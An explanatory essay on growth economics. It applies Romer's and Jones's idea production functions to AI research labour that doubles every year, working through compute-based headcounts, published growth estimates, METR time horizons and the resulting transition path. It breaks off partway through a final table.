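# Economic growth when AI research labour doubles every year

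## Why growth models count researchers

Growth economics, the study of why average incomes rise over decades, has a standard way to work out how fast technology and the economy grow if the amount of research AI systems do doubles every year. Since about 1990, its leading models have treated new technology as the output of research work, and each has a term for the amount of that work. The economists who built the models had human scientists and engineers in mind, but nothing in the equations requires a human. So in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask what happens when AI automates the production of ideas as well as goods.

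Economists built these models to explain why incomes have grown so steadily. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021) estimates that US income per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold over the whole period.

### Total factor productivity

Some of the rise comes from accumulation, since a worker today has more machinery and buildings to work with than a worker in 1875. Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that accumulation alone cannot keep incomes growing, because it has diminishing returns. A second computer on the same desk adds less than the first. For incomes to keep growing, something else has to make the same workers and machines produce more.

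Economists measure technological progress by subtraction. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3 percent in a year, while labour grows by 1 percent. If capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds, growth in the two inputs accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of output growth. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes changes that have little to do with invention, such as workers moving into jobs that suit them better. Growth economists still use it to measure the technology level, the stock of useful ideas, because nobody can count ideas directly across a whole economy.

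### Why an idea is not like a machine

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents others from using it at the same time, as with a lathe or an hour of a surgeon's time. Ideas are nonrival because any number of people can use one at once. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference.

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) describes a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If the firm also doubles the engineering time, and this yields a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories can make, then it has doubled every input and tripled the storage it produces. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It follows solely from the design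 being nonrival, meaning that any number of factories can use it at once. Copying the factories and workers already doubles output, so with any improvement in the design, output more than doubles.

Romer contrasts a design with a skill, such as a person's ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when that person dies. A blueprint or a chemical formula outlives its inventor and costs almost nothing to copy. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Once researchers had worked out the right proportions of salts, sugar and water, any number of parents could use the recipe to save a child with diarrhoea without using it up.

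Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. If a country doubles both its population and its output of cars, there are no more cars per person than before. If it doubles its researchers and they find twice as many ideas, everyone can use all of them. This is why growth models include the number of researchers. Because ideas cross borders, the relevant number is closer to the world total than to any one country's. As Jones remarks, nobody believes that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only because of what its own researchers invent.

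### The idea production function

The idea production function is the equation that links research to technology. In words, the growth rate of technology rises with the amount of research work going on, and falls as the technology already in hand becomes more advanced. In symbols:

growth of A = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is a percentage per year, and a is a constant that sets the scale.

S is research labour, the total research work that humans and AI systems do in a year, measured in human researchers. If 1,000 people work in a field and AI systems do as much research as another 500 people would, S is 1,500. A is the technology level. When A rises from 100 to 102, the same workers with the same machines produce 2 percent more.

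The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, is the percentage rise in the rate of innovation when research labour at a given moment rises by 1 percent. Two laboratories that race to develop the same vaccine do twice the work of one but may produce only a single vaccine. If λ is 1, there is no such waste, and doubling S doubles the rate of innovation. If λ is 0.5, doubling S multiplies the rate by only about 1.4.

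The fishing-out parameter, β, sets how fast research productivity (the growth that a given amount of research labour yields) falls as technology advances. The name refers to a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers achieve if β is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if β is 2. A low λ describes a separate loss, in which each researcher contributes less because many others are working at the same time.

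Many papers write the same equation for the absolute addition to A, with an exponent φ on A that equals 1 − β. This form makes it easier to see how earlier discoveries affect later research. If β is 0.5, φ is also 0.5, and earlier discoveries help today's researchers add more to the stock each year than their predecessors did with the same effort. Each further percentage point of growth still takes more research than the one before, because the stock is larger. Absolute additions become harder to make only when β exceeds 1.

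### Romer's model and Jones's

Romer's equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. The A on the right-hand side then drops out, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to research labour. (Romer measured research labour as human capital, meaning researchers' schooling and training.) In this case, researchers' productivity rises in proportion to the stock of knowledge, so an engineer today is more productive than an equally trained engineer a century ago. A constant amount of research labour can therefore sustain steady exponential growth indefinitely, and a larger amount produces faster growth. Any policy that moves people into research, such as a subsidy, permanently raises the growth rate.

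Romer acknowledged that, with β at zero, "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result". He chose this form partly because it made the mathematics tractable and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He thought theory could not settle whether they were diminishing or one day would, because this was an empirical question.

Evidence soon contradicted Romer's equation. Romer had held the supply of human capital fixed, but the number of researchers had been rising for decades, so his equation implied that growth should have kept accelerating. Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown exponentially while growth rates showed no trend. Jones (2002) reports that the share of US workers in R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of 1 percent.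 Because the workforce also grew, Romer's equation implies that technology should have advanced more than three times as fast in 1993 as in 1950, but measured TFP growth was stable or falling.

In a companion paper, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model to fit this record. The change amounts to letting β be positive. Its effect becomes clear from asking when technology can grow at a constant rate. The term S^λ pushes the growth rate up, and A^(−β) drags it down. The two cancel only if λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A, which gives

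steady-state growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of S

With λ at 1 and β at 2, a research force that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technology growth of 2 percent. If the research force stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on a factor outside the model. As long as all researchers are people, that factor is population growth, because the research force cannot grow faster than the population for ever.

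The flat growth record rules out Romer's equation as he wrote it but does not by itself establish Jones's. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into the number of researchers times their productivity, and found that the number rose while productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. That fits a positive β, but Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that such data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so very low values of both would fit about as well as high values of both. At the extreme, β could be zero, as Romer had it, with research so hard to do in parallel that extra researchers add almost nothing. Trammell and Korinek also describe models in which incentives limit growth, because an inventor profits only until the next invention arrives, so firms will not pay for an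 ever faster stream of inventions.

A separate dissent concerns why growth has been disappointing. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, describes a study by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and their coauthors of more than four decades of data on US firms. They found that firms got at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that ideas translated into firm growth about as well as ever. They attribute the decline in growth to a trend common to all firms, regardless of their research. If that is right, part of the disappointing growth that Jones attributes to fishing-out has another cause, and more researchers would produce more ideas without necessarily speeding up growth. However, patents and firm growth are not the same as TFP, and the finding casts doubt on Jones's explanation of the aggregate puzzle without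 resolving it.

Trammell and Korinek start from Jones's form to model research by machines, with β and λ in the same roles. The choice matters for AI because when research labour doubles every year, the growth rate also doubles every year under Romer's equation but levels off under Jones's.

### Levels and growth rates

Romer and Jones agree that more researchers make an economy richer, but they disagree about whether a one-time increase in researchers changes the level of technology or its growth rate, the percentage by which it rises each year. A level effect puts the economy on a higher path that eventually grows at the same rate as the old one. With a growth effect, the new path keeps growing faster, and the percentage gap between the two widens without limit.

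In two hypothetical economies, technology grows by 2 percent a year. One follows Romer's equation with a constant research force. The other follows Jones's, with λ and β both equal to 1 and a research force that grows by 2 percent a year. The number of researchers then doubles overnight in both, and everything else goes on as before.

| Years after the doubling | Romer: growth of A | Romer: A relative to old path | Jones: growth of A | Jones: A relative to old path |
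|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.00 | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 1.22 | 3.4% | 1.18 |
| 50 | 4.0% | 2.72 | 2.5% | 1.63 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 7.39 | 2.1% | 1.86 |
| Long run | 4.0% | no limit | 2.0% | 2.00 |

The two economies are hard to tell apart for the first decade. Growth in the Jones economy then falls back towards 2 percent, and its technology ends up twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been. In general, doubling research labour once multiplies the long-run level of technology by 2^(λ/β).

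The table also shows how long a level effect can take to complete. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth, even though it is the only source of growth in the long run in his model. The rest comes from rising education, a better allocation of talent and a growing share of people in research. These changes raise the level of income, but none can continue indefinitely. The share of people in research, for example, cannot pass 100 percent. In the historical record, a long series of such changes can look like a permanent growth rate for most of a century.

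### What a doubling every year means

In Jones's model, steady-state growth depends on the growth rate of research labour, which AI could change far more than any plausible change in population could. Research labour that doubles every year grows 100 percent annually, but the steady-state formula uses the continuously compounded rate, which is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 69 percent a year. After a decade of doubling, research labour would be 1,024 times its starting level. It would triple in 19 months, whereas the share of US workers in research took 43 years to triple.

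The supply of computing hardware has already grown this fast. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's Nvidia chips, which run most AI systems, has doubled about every ten months for the last six years. But chips are not researchers, and the doubling applies at first only to the AI part of S. If AI systems do 1 percent of all research work, doubling that work in a year raises total research labour by only 1 percent.

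## How AI systems are counted as researchers

An AI system does research by running on chips, so forecasters count AI researchers by working out how many of them the available chips could run for a year. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI affects the economy, additional running copies of an AI system count as additional "digital workers". The arithmetic is a multiplication followed by a division:

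AI research labour = (computing spent on running models for research × software efficiency) / computing needed for one researcher-year

Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Software efficiency is the amount of work each operation yields, relative to a base date, for a model of fixed quality. The number of researcher-equivalents is the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency, then divided by the computing that a model at the base date would use to add as much to research as one human does in a year.

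If a new model gives the same answers with a third of the operations, every chip already installed can run three times as many AI researchers. Better hardware raises the count only as companies buy and install it.

The formula does not include training. A developer trains a model once, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until it performs well. Copying the weights then costs almost nothing, as with the disk-drive design in Romer's example. Running the trained model, called inference, uses computing power every time, and a digital worker does work only while the model is running.

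### A worked example

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, the economists Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that AI chips in the United States did as much computing in 2025 as 10.7 million H100s running all year. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a standard unit of computing power, and *GATE* puts its speed at about 10^15 operations a second. Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half of this computing, equivalent to 5.35 million H100s, went to inference.

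Suppose that 5 percent of the inference was research and that a researcher-year needs ten H100s running all year. Both figures are assumptions that aren't based on any measurement. AI systems would then have supplied 5.35 million × 0.05 / 10, or about 27,000 researcher-equivalents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites a count of roughly ten million human researchers worldwide, so AI would have done about 0.3 percent as much research as people did.

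The figure of ten chips per researcher is the least certain number here. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite an estimate that a human brain performs around 10^24 operations in learning what an adult knows. Spread over 20 or 30 years, that equals the output of between one and two H100s. But a model may need far more computing than a brain for the same work, especially if it attempts a problem many times before it succeeds. As a rough check, Korinek and McKelvey's totals imply that an H100 costs about $20,500 a year to rent. If one chip could replace a scientist, laboratories would be replacing scientists with chips on a vast scale. Ten chips would cost $205,000 a year, which is closer to what a senior scientist costs in a rich country.

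If the error in the divisor is the same every year, it changes the level of AI research labour but not its growth rate. The error shifts the date at which AI research labour reaches ten million, by less when growth is faster. The table gives the number of years from 2025 to that date, assuming that models can do all of a researcher's work and that the other assumptions are unchanged.

| H100s per researcher-year | Researcher-equivalents in 2025 | Years, if doubling yearly | Years, if growing 5-fold | Years, if growing 25-fold |
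|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 267,500 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 26,750 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2,675 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 268 | 15.2 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

If two estimates of the divisor differ by a factor of a thousand, the dates they imply differ by ten years when AI research labour doubles every year, but by only about two years when it grows 25-fold a year. This is why the debate in the literature is mostly about growth rates.

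### The 25-fold estimate

The 25-fold rate comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who calculated it from trends as of early 2025. The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given quality by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in effective training compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, which they round down to 10-fold a year.

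They then assume that developers use all of this progress to reduce the computing needed to run models, and none of it to make them more capable. A 10-fold increase in effective training compute would then let the same chips run ten times as many copies at constant quality. The computing available for inference was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of copies would grow about 25-fold a year.

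The step from training to running costs is the most open to doubt. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with price data. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and within three years a better-scoring model cost about $0.04, a fall of roughly 10-fold a year. However, token prices fall partly because hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year on their own figures, and growth in inference computing already includes better hardware. Removing this overlap lowers the total from 25-fold a year to about 18-fold. One of their footnotes describes a less favourable rule, under which the cost of running models halves only when effective training compute rises fourfold. Tenfold growth in training then makes models only 3.2 times as efficient to run, and the total falls to about 8-fold a year.

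MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 25 as a low estimate. It omits improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, which Anthropic informally estimated at another factor of three a year. Including them would raise the total to 75-fold a year.

They also give a slower scenario for the decade after AI systems match human researchers in total output. In this scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and inference computing doubles each year, so AI research labour grows 5-fold a year. Over ten years it grows about ten-million-fold, enough in their model for more than three centuries of technological progress at today's pace.

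They use a growth rate of at most 4 percent a year for human researchers, taken from the work of Bloom and colleagues, and describe 25-fold annual growth as 600 times faster. They get this ratio by dividing an annual rise of 2,400 percent by one of 4 percent. The steady-state formula requires continuously compounded rates, which are 322 percent and 3.9 percent, a ratio of about 82. For the 5-fold scenario, the ratio is about 41, compared with 100 under their method.

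### More recent growth rates

Korinek and McKelvey estimate the electricity that US data centres use, convert it into hours of work by each type of chip, and price those hours at rental rates. In their data, which run to the end of 2025, the growth of computing had not slowed. Raw computing more than tripled each year, growing by 212 percent in 2024 and 214 percent in 2025. Spending, valued at those rental rates, grew by a little over 140 percent.

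The quality adjustment uses the lowest price in each performance tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Within a tier, the price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. The length of models' answers also rose 2.2-fold a year, so useful output per dollar grew about 16-fold. Multiplying this by the growth in spending gives growth in inference output of about 39-fold a year. Training output, adjusted for better algorithms, grew almost 9-fold. The average of the two is the headline figure, growth of more than 2,200 percent a year, or about 24-fold.

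Korinek and McKelvey's figure of 24 averages training with inference, so its closeness to MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25 is largely a coincidence. A better model adds no workers until someone runs it, so the 39-fold growth in inference output is the closer counterpart to AI research labour.

The table lists a yearly doubling alongside these rates. The US figures are for 2025 and come from Korinek and McKelvey. The rest, apart from the benchmark, come from MacAskill and Moorhouse.

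| Quantity | Multiplies each year by | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 1.04 | 18 years |
| Yearly doubling (the benchmark) | 2 | 12 months |
| US spending on AI computing | 2.4 | 9 months |
| Inference computing, early-2025 trend | 2.5 | 9 months |
| US AI computing, unadjusted | 3.1 | 7 months |
| AI research labour, slower scenario | 5 | 5 months |
| US AI output, quality-adjusted | 24 | 2.6 months |
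| AI research labour, early-2025 trend | 25 | 2.6 months |
| US inference output, quality-adjusted | 39 | 2.3 months |

A yearly doubling is far faster than any growth in human research labour, but slower than every AI trend in the table, including the growth in dollars spent. Even if software stopped improving, adding chips at the recent pace would more than double the number of copies each year. AI research labour could therefore still double every year if research work grew somewhat more slowly than the number of copies and the chip build-out slowed somewhat.

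A slowdown is likely at some point. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to run into power limits and other constraints within a decade, after growing perhaps another 10,000-fold. In *GATE*, the stock of chips loses about 30 percent of its capacity a year to failure and obsolescence, so doubling it in a year means buying about 1.3 times the starting amount. Costs in the model also rise steeply with the speed of expansion, because chip factories take around two years to build.

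### Cheaper answers and other uses

The quality-adjusted rates depend on the price of work that AI could already do. If a model that can summarise papers but cannot design an experiment becomes 16 times cheaper to run, the price index records a 16-fold gain, even if laboratories already had as many summaries as they could use.

Korinek and McKelvey concede that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They compare AI with semiconductors, whose quality-adjusted output grew enormously for decades while the industry's share of the economy stayed modest, because prices fell almost as fast as output rose. They think AI may be different because it could replace human labour, which earlier chips only assisted. Until it does, the 39-fold increase is best read as growth in the capacity to do last year's tasks. How much research grows as a result depends on which tasks were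 limiting it.

Most of the computing also goes to uses other than research, such as customers' emails, code and homework, and no company publishes the share that advances science or technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that this share stays constant, in which case it does not affect the growth rate. If it rose from 5 percent to 50 percent, AI research labour would grow tenfold on top of growth from other sources, equivalent to more than three years of doubling. But such a rise can happen only once, as with the rising share of people in research. The share could also fall if other customers outbid laboratories for chips.

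### Numbers and ability

The 25-fold estimate assumes that the number of copies grows while the ability of each copy stays fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this understates the growth of AI research labour, because developers can choose to run fewer but smarter models. A large enough gain in ability can outweigh almost any gain in numbers. They mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the strongest player of the time, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

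The same game is an argument against headcounts. If models lack an ability that research requires, extra copies may never make up for it. A headcount that assumes ten chips per researcher would then count AI systems that cannot do the job.

Developers can, up to a point, run fewer AI researchers but make each more capable, by letting a model work longer on each problem or make many attempts. In *GATE*, using 10 to 100 times as much computing to run a model has about the same effect as a tenfold larger training run. At 100 times, the same chips run a hundredth as many researchers. This substitution works over only a few factors of ten, beyond which only a larger training run will help. GATE therefore has one equation for the share of tasks that AI can do, which depends mainly on training, and another for the number of digital workers on each of those tasks, which depends on inference.

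### Why a time horizon is not a headcount

The best-known evidence on ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the horizon of the leading models was around 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling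 time has fallen to about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

The horizon describes how hard a task one copy of a model can manage, so it would be a mistake to enter this tenfold growth in the idea production function as growth in research labour. If a company bought ten times as many chips and used them to run more copies of the same model, its AI research labour would rise but the horizon would not change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon also does not measure how long AI agents work, since they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

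The same multiple of the time horizon can represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend in horizons is more certain than their levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. It also found that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

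METR's tasks are also tidier than research. They are self-contained, and the people METR times on them know little of the background, much like new hires. Horizons look much shorter inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work with extrapolations from METR's results, at a success rate of 80 percent. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These figures are one commentator's calculations from company data, but OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

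The gap is widest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In one task in METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving on such tasks too. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has few tasks of this kind, so the speed of improvement is hard to judge. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

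A single divisor is therefore too simple for converting chips into researchers. In coding, or in optimisation with a measurable target, AI can do a researcher-year of work with a finite number of chips, and that number is falling. Choosing which question to pursue may still require so many chips that people do nearly all of that work.

### Parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity between AI and human research effort as the point when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would, regardless of how many copies are running or whether any one of them resembles a scientist. In 2025, they thought parity was likely within two decades and possible within a few years. The date depends on the models' ability as well as their numbers, so the years in the worked example are too early if models cannot yet do some essential part of the job.

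At Anthropic, AI may already contribute more to research than the human staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

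Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses that doubling to estimate how much labour has increased. Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI capabilities depend on both software ideas and training compute, so if ideas alone caused the speed-up, they must have been arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Ideas need both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on ideas rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen 4-fold to 9-fold. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates about 10-fold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

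Cotra's tenfold figure means each researcher works as if ten times faster. This is worth more than nine additional colleagues, because colleagues have to coordinate and often duplicate each other's work. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, Anthropic would be well past parity in its own research. But AI research is unusually well suited to help from AI, since much of it is programming and the people doing it build the models. There is no comparable estimate for the world's ten million researchers, who include chemists, agronomists and clinicians.

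Parity matters to the growth calculation because it is roughly when growth in AI research labour begins to dominate growth in the total. Suppose human research labour stays constant and AI research labour doubles every year. Four years before parity, AI does a sixteenth as much research as people do, so the next doubling raises total research labour by only 6 percent. The first doubling after parity raises it by 50 percent. Four years after parity, the yearly rise is 94 percent, and total research labour nearly doubles every year from then on.

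## What a yearly doubling does to the rate of innovation

A few years after parity, total research labour doubles almost every year. How fast technology then advances depends on two exponents in the idea production function. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set the duplication parameter λ at 0.75 and the fishing-out parameter β at 2.4. Both values come from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the first and fitted the second to US data for 1930 to 2015. Research effort grew by a little over 4 percent a year in that period. At 4 percent, these exponents imply that technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, which is the starting rate in the calculations that follow.

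Doubling research labour every year has a very different effect from doubling it once and then going back to 4 percent growth.

### A single doubling

If a second research force appeared overnight, as large as the human one and growing at the same 4 percent a year, the growth rate of technology would jump from 1.25 to 2.1 percent a year, an increase by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.68.

The jump then fades as ideas become harder to find. Jones derives a formula for the half-life, the time it takes the growth rate to move halfway back to its steady state:

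half-life = ln((g₀ + g\*) / g₀) / (β × g\*)

Here g₀ is the growth rate just after the change and g\* is the steady-state rate. With g₀ at 2.1 percent and g\* at 1.25 percent, the half-life is about 16 years. The half-life depends heavily on β. In Jones's examples, growth starts at 2 percent and falls toward 1 percent, and getting halfway takes 14 years if β is 3 but 203 years if β is 0.2.

An extra doubling of research labour eventually makes technology 2^(0.75/2.4) = 1.24 times as advanced as it would have been. At the old pace, a gain of 24 percent takes about 17 years, which is also how long the human research force takes to double when it grows by 4 percent a year. The extra doubling therefore eventually advances technology as much as an ordinary one, but most of the gain takes decades to arrive.

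### A doubling every year

When research labour doubles every year, the next doubling comes long before the effect of the last one has faded. The steady-state formula gives the rate at which technology eventually grows:

steady-state growth of A = (λ / β) × ln 2 = 0.3125 × 69.3 percent = 21.7 percent a year

This rate is continuously compounded and is equivalent to a 24 percent rise in technology from one year to the next. A single doubling of research labour eventually raises technology by the same amount. Each doubling takes time to have its full effect, but once growth has settled, the delayed effects of all the earlier doublings add up to one full effect every year. Technology then doubles every 3.2 years, compared with every 55 years at the old pace.

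Growth at this rate would be extremely fast but not explosive, because the rate stops rising. The research labour added each year equals the previous year's total, but all of it goes into offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Under Romer's equation, growth would instead rise from 1.25 percent to 1,280 percent a year after ten doublings.

The result also depends on the assumption that research labour doubles every year whatever the researchers discover. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the same equation but lets AI research labour increase as AI improves, and growth can then keep accelerating.

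### What history fixes

The two exponents enter the steady-state formula only as a ratio, λ/β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain that this ratio, the returns to research effort, can be read directly from the past. If technology and research inputs have both been growing exponentially, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the inputs. Here that is 1.25/4, or 0.3125. The steady state under a yearly doubling can therefore be written without either exponent:

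steady-state growth of A = 1.25 percent × (69.3 / 4) = 21.7 percent a year

The model multiplies past growth by about 17, the ratio of the new growth rate of research labour to the old one. Changing how much of the historical decline in research productivity is attributed to duplication and how much to fishing-out barely changes the result. Bloom and colleagues' other estimate, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, gives growth of 22.4 percent.

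This makes the steady state easy to calculate, but any error in the two historical growth rates carries over into the result. Erdil and colleagues call dividing one growth rate by the other the "naive" method and consider it suitable only for rough estimates. One difficulty is deciding whose work to count. For chess software, the input could be the people who write the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. The same problem applies to the whole economy. If the relevant research labour had grown by 8 percent a year instead of 4, the steady state under a yearly doubling would be about 11 percent, and if it had grown by only 2 percent, it would be 43 percent.

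TFP is also an imperfect measure of ideas. In Jones's rough accounting for the United States since the 1950s, TFP grew by 1.3 percent a year. Better allocation of resources contributed 0.3 points of that, mainly because discrimination kept fewer women and Black Americans out of jobs that suited them. Removing the same share from the 1.25 percent lowers the steady state from 22 to about 17 percent.

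A more basic problem is that the data often fail to show that research inputs matter at all. Erdil and colleagues tested whether measured inputs explain the path of technology better than an equation in which λ is zero, meaning research labour has no effect. Often no available measure did significantly better. Research may still matter, because statistical tests have very little to work with when inputs and output both follow steady trends. But the ratio of 0.3125 therefore rests mostly on the theory that research causes growth, and much less on any observed response of growth to research.

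The yearly doubling also soon goes beyond past experience. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research effort grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, a little over four doublings in 90 years. A yearly doubling produces the same growth in less than five years. After that, the calculation assumes that the old ratio holds for a research force far larger than any that has existed.

### The path to faster growth

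The steady state is where growth ends up, and getting there takes time. The path follows from the idea production function. If g stands for the growth rate of technology, the equation implies that

growth of g = λ × growth of S − β × g

The first term on the right is a constant push from the growth of research labour. When research labour doubles every year, the push is 0.75 × 69.3, or 52 percent a year. The second term is the drag from ideas becoming harder to find, and it gets stronger as technology advances faster. At the start it is only 2.4 × 1.25, or 3 percent a year, so the growth rate of technology initially rises by about 49 percent a year. The drag then increases until it equals the push, which happens when technology is growing by 21.7 percent a year.

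A quantity that behaves like this follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that biologists use for a population filling its habitat. In this case the curve is

g after t years = g\* / (1 + (g\*/g₀ − 1) × 2^(−λt))

Jones also solves for the level of technology. With a yearly doubling, his solution becomes

A after t years = A₀ × [1 + (g₀/g\*) × (2^(λt) − 1)]^(1/β)

The table applies these formulas to a starting rate of 1.25 percent. The figures are new calculations that do not appear in Jones or in MacAskill and Moorhouse. The fourth column gives the number of years the same gain in technology would have taken at the old pace. The last column covers a different case, in which AI systems start out doing only 1 percent as much research as people.

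| Year | Total research labour (start = 1) | Growth of A, percent a year | Years of progress at the old pace | Growth of A if AI starts at 1 percent of human research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 7.1 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 9.8 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 12.6 | 27 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 128 | 15.2 | 38 | 2.0 |
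| 8 | 256 | 17.3 | 51 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 512 | 18.8 | 66 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19.9 | 81 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 21.5 | 165 | 16.7 |

When research labour doubles every year, growth gets halfway to its new steady state in 5.6 years, whereas the effect of a single doubling takes 16 years to fade by half. The half-life is shorter when research labour grows faster. Most of the progress still comes late, with 18 years' worth of progress in the first five years and 43 years' worth in the last three.

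The last column assumes that the human research force keeps growing by 4 percent a year while AI research labour doubles. After five years AI research labour has grown 32-fold, but technology is advancing by only 1.5 percent a year, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in TFP. AI research labour reaches parity with human research labour after seven years, when growth is still only 2 percent. Growth then rises to 5 percent in year ten and almost 17 percent in year fifteen, following roughly the same path as in the third column, but seven years later. Over the first ten years, technology makes only about 16 years' worth of progress at the old pace, although AI research labour grows as much as total research labour does in the other case.

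### The speed depends on more than the ratio

The ratio of λ to β determines the steady-state growth rate, but the speed of the transition depends on λ. Growth in research labour pushes up the growth rate of technology by λ times the growth of that labour, so technology responds faster to additional researchers when λ is high. Three pairs of values for λ and β show how much the speed can differ. They all have the ratio 0.3125, so they fit past growth equally well and lead to the same steady state of 21.7 percent.

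| λ | β | Growth of A after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 51 |
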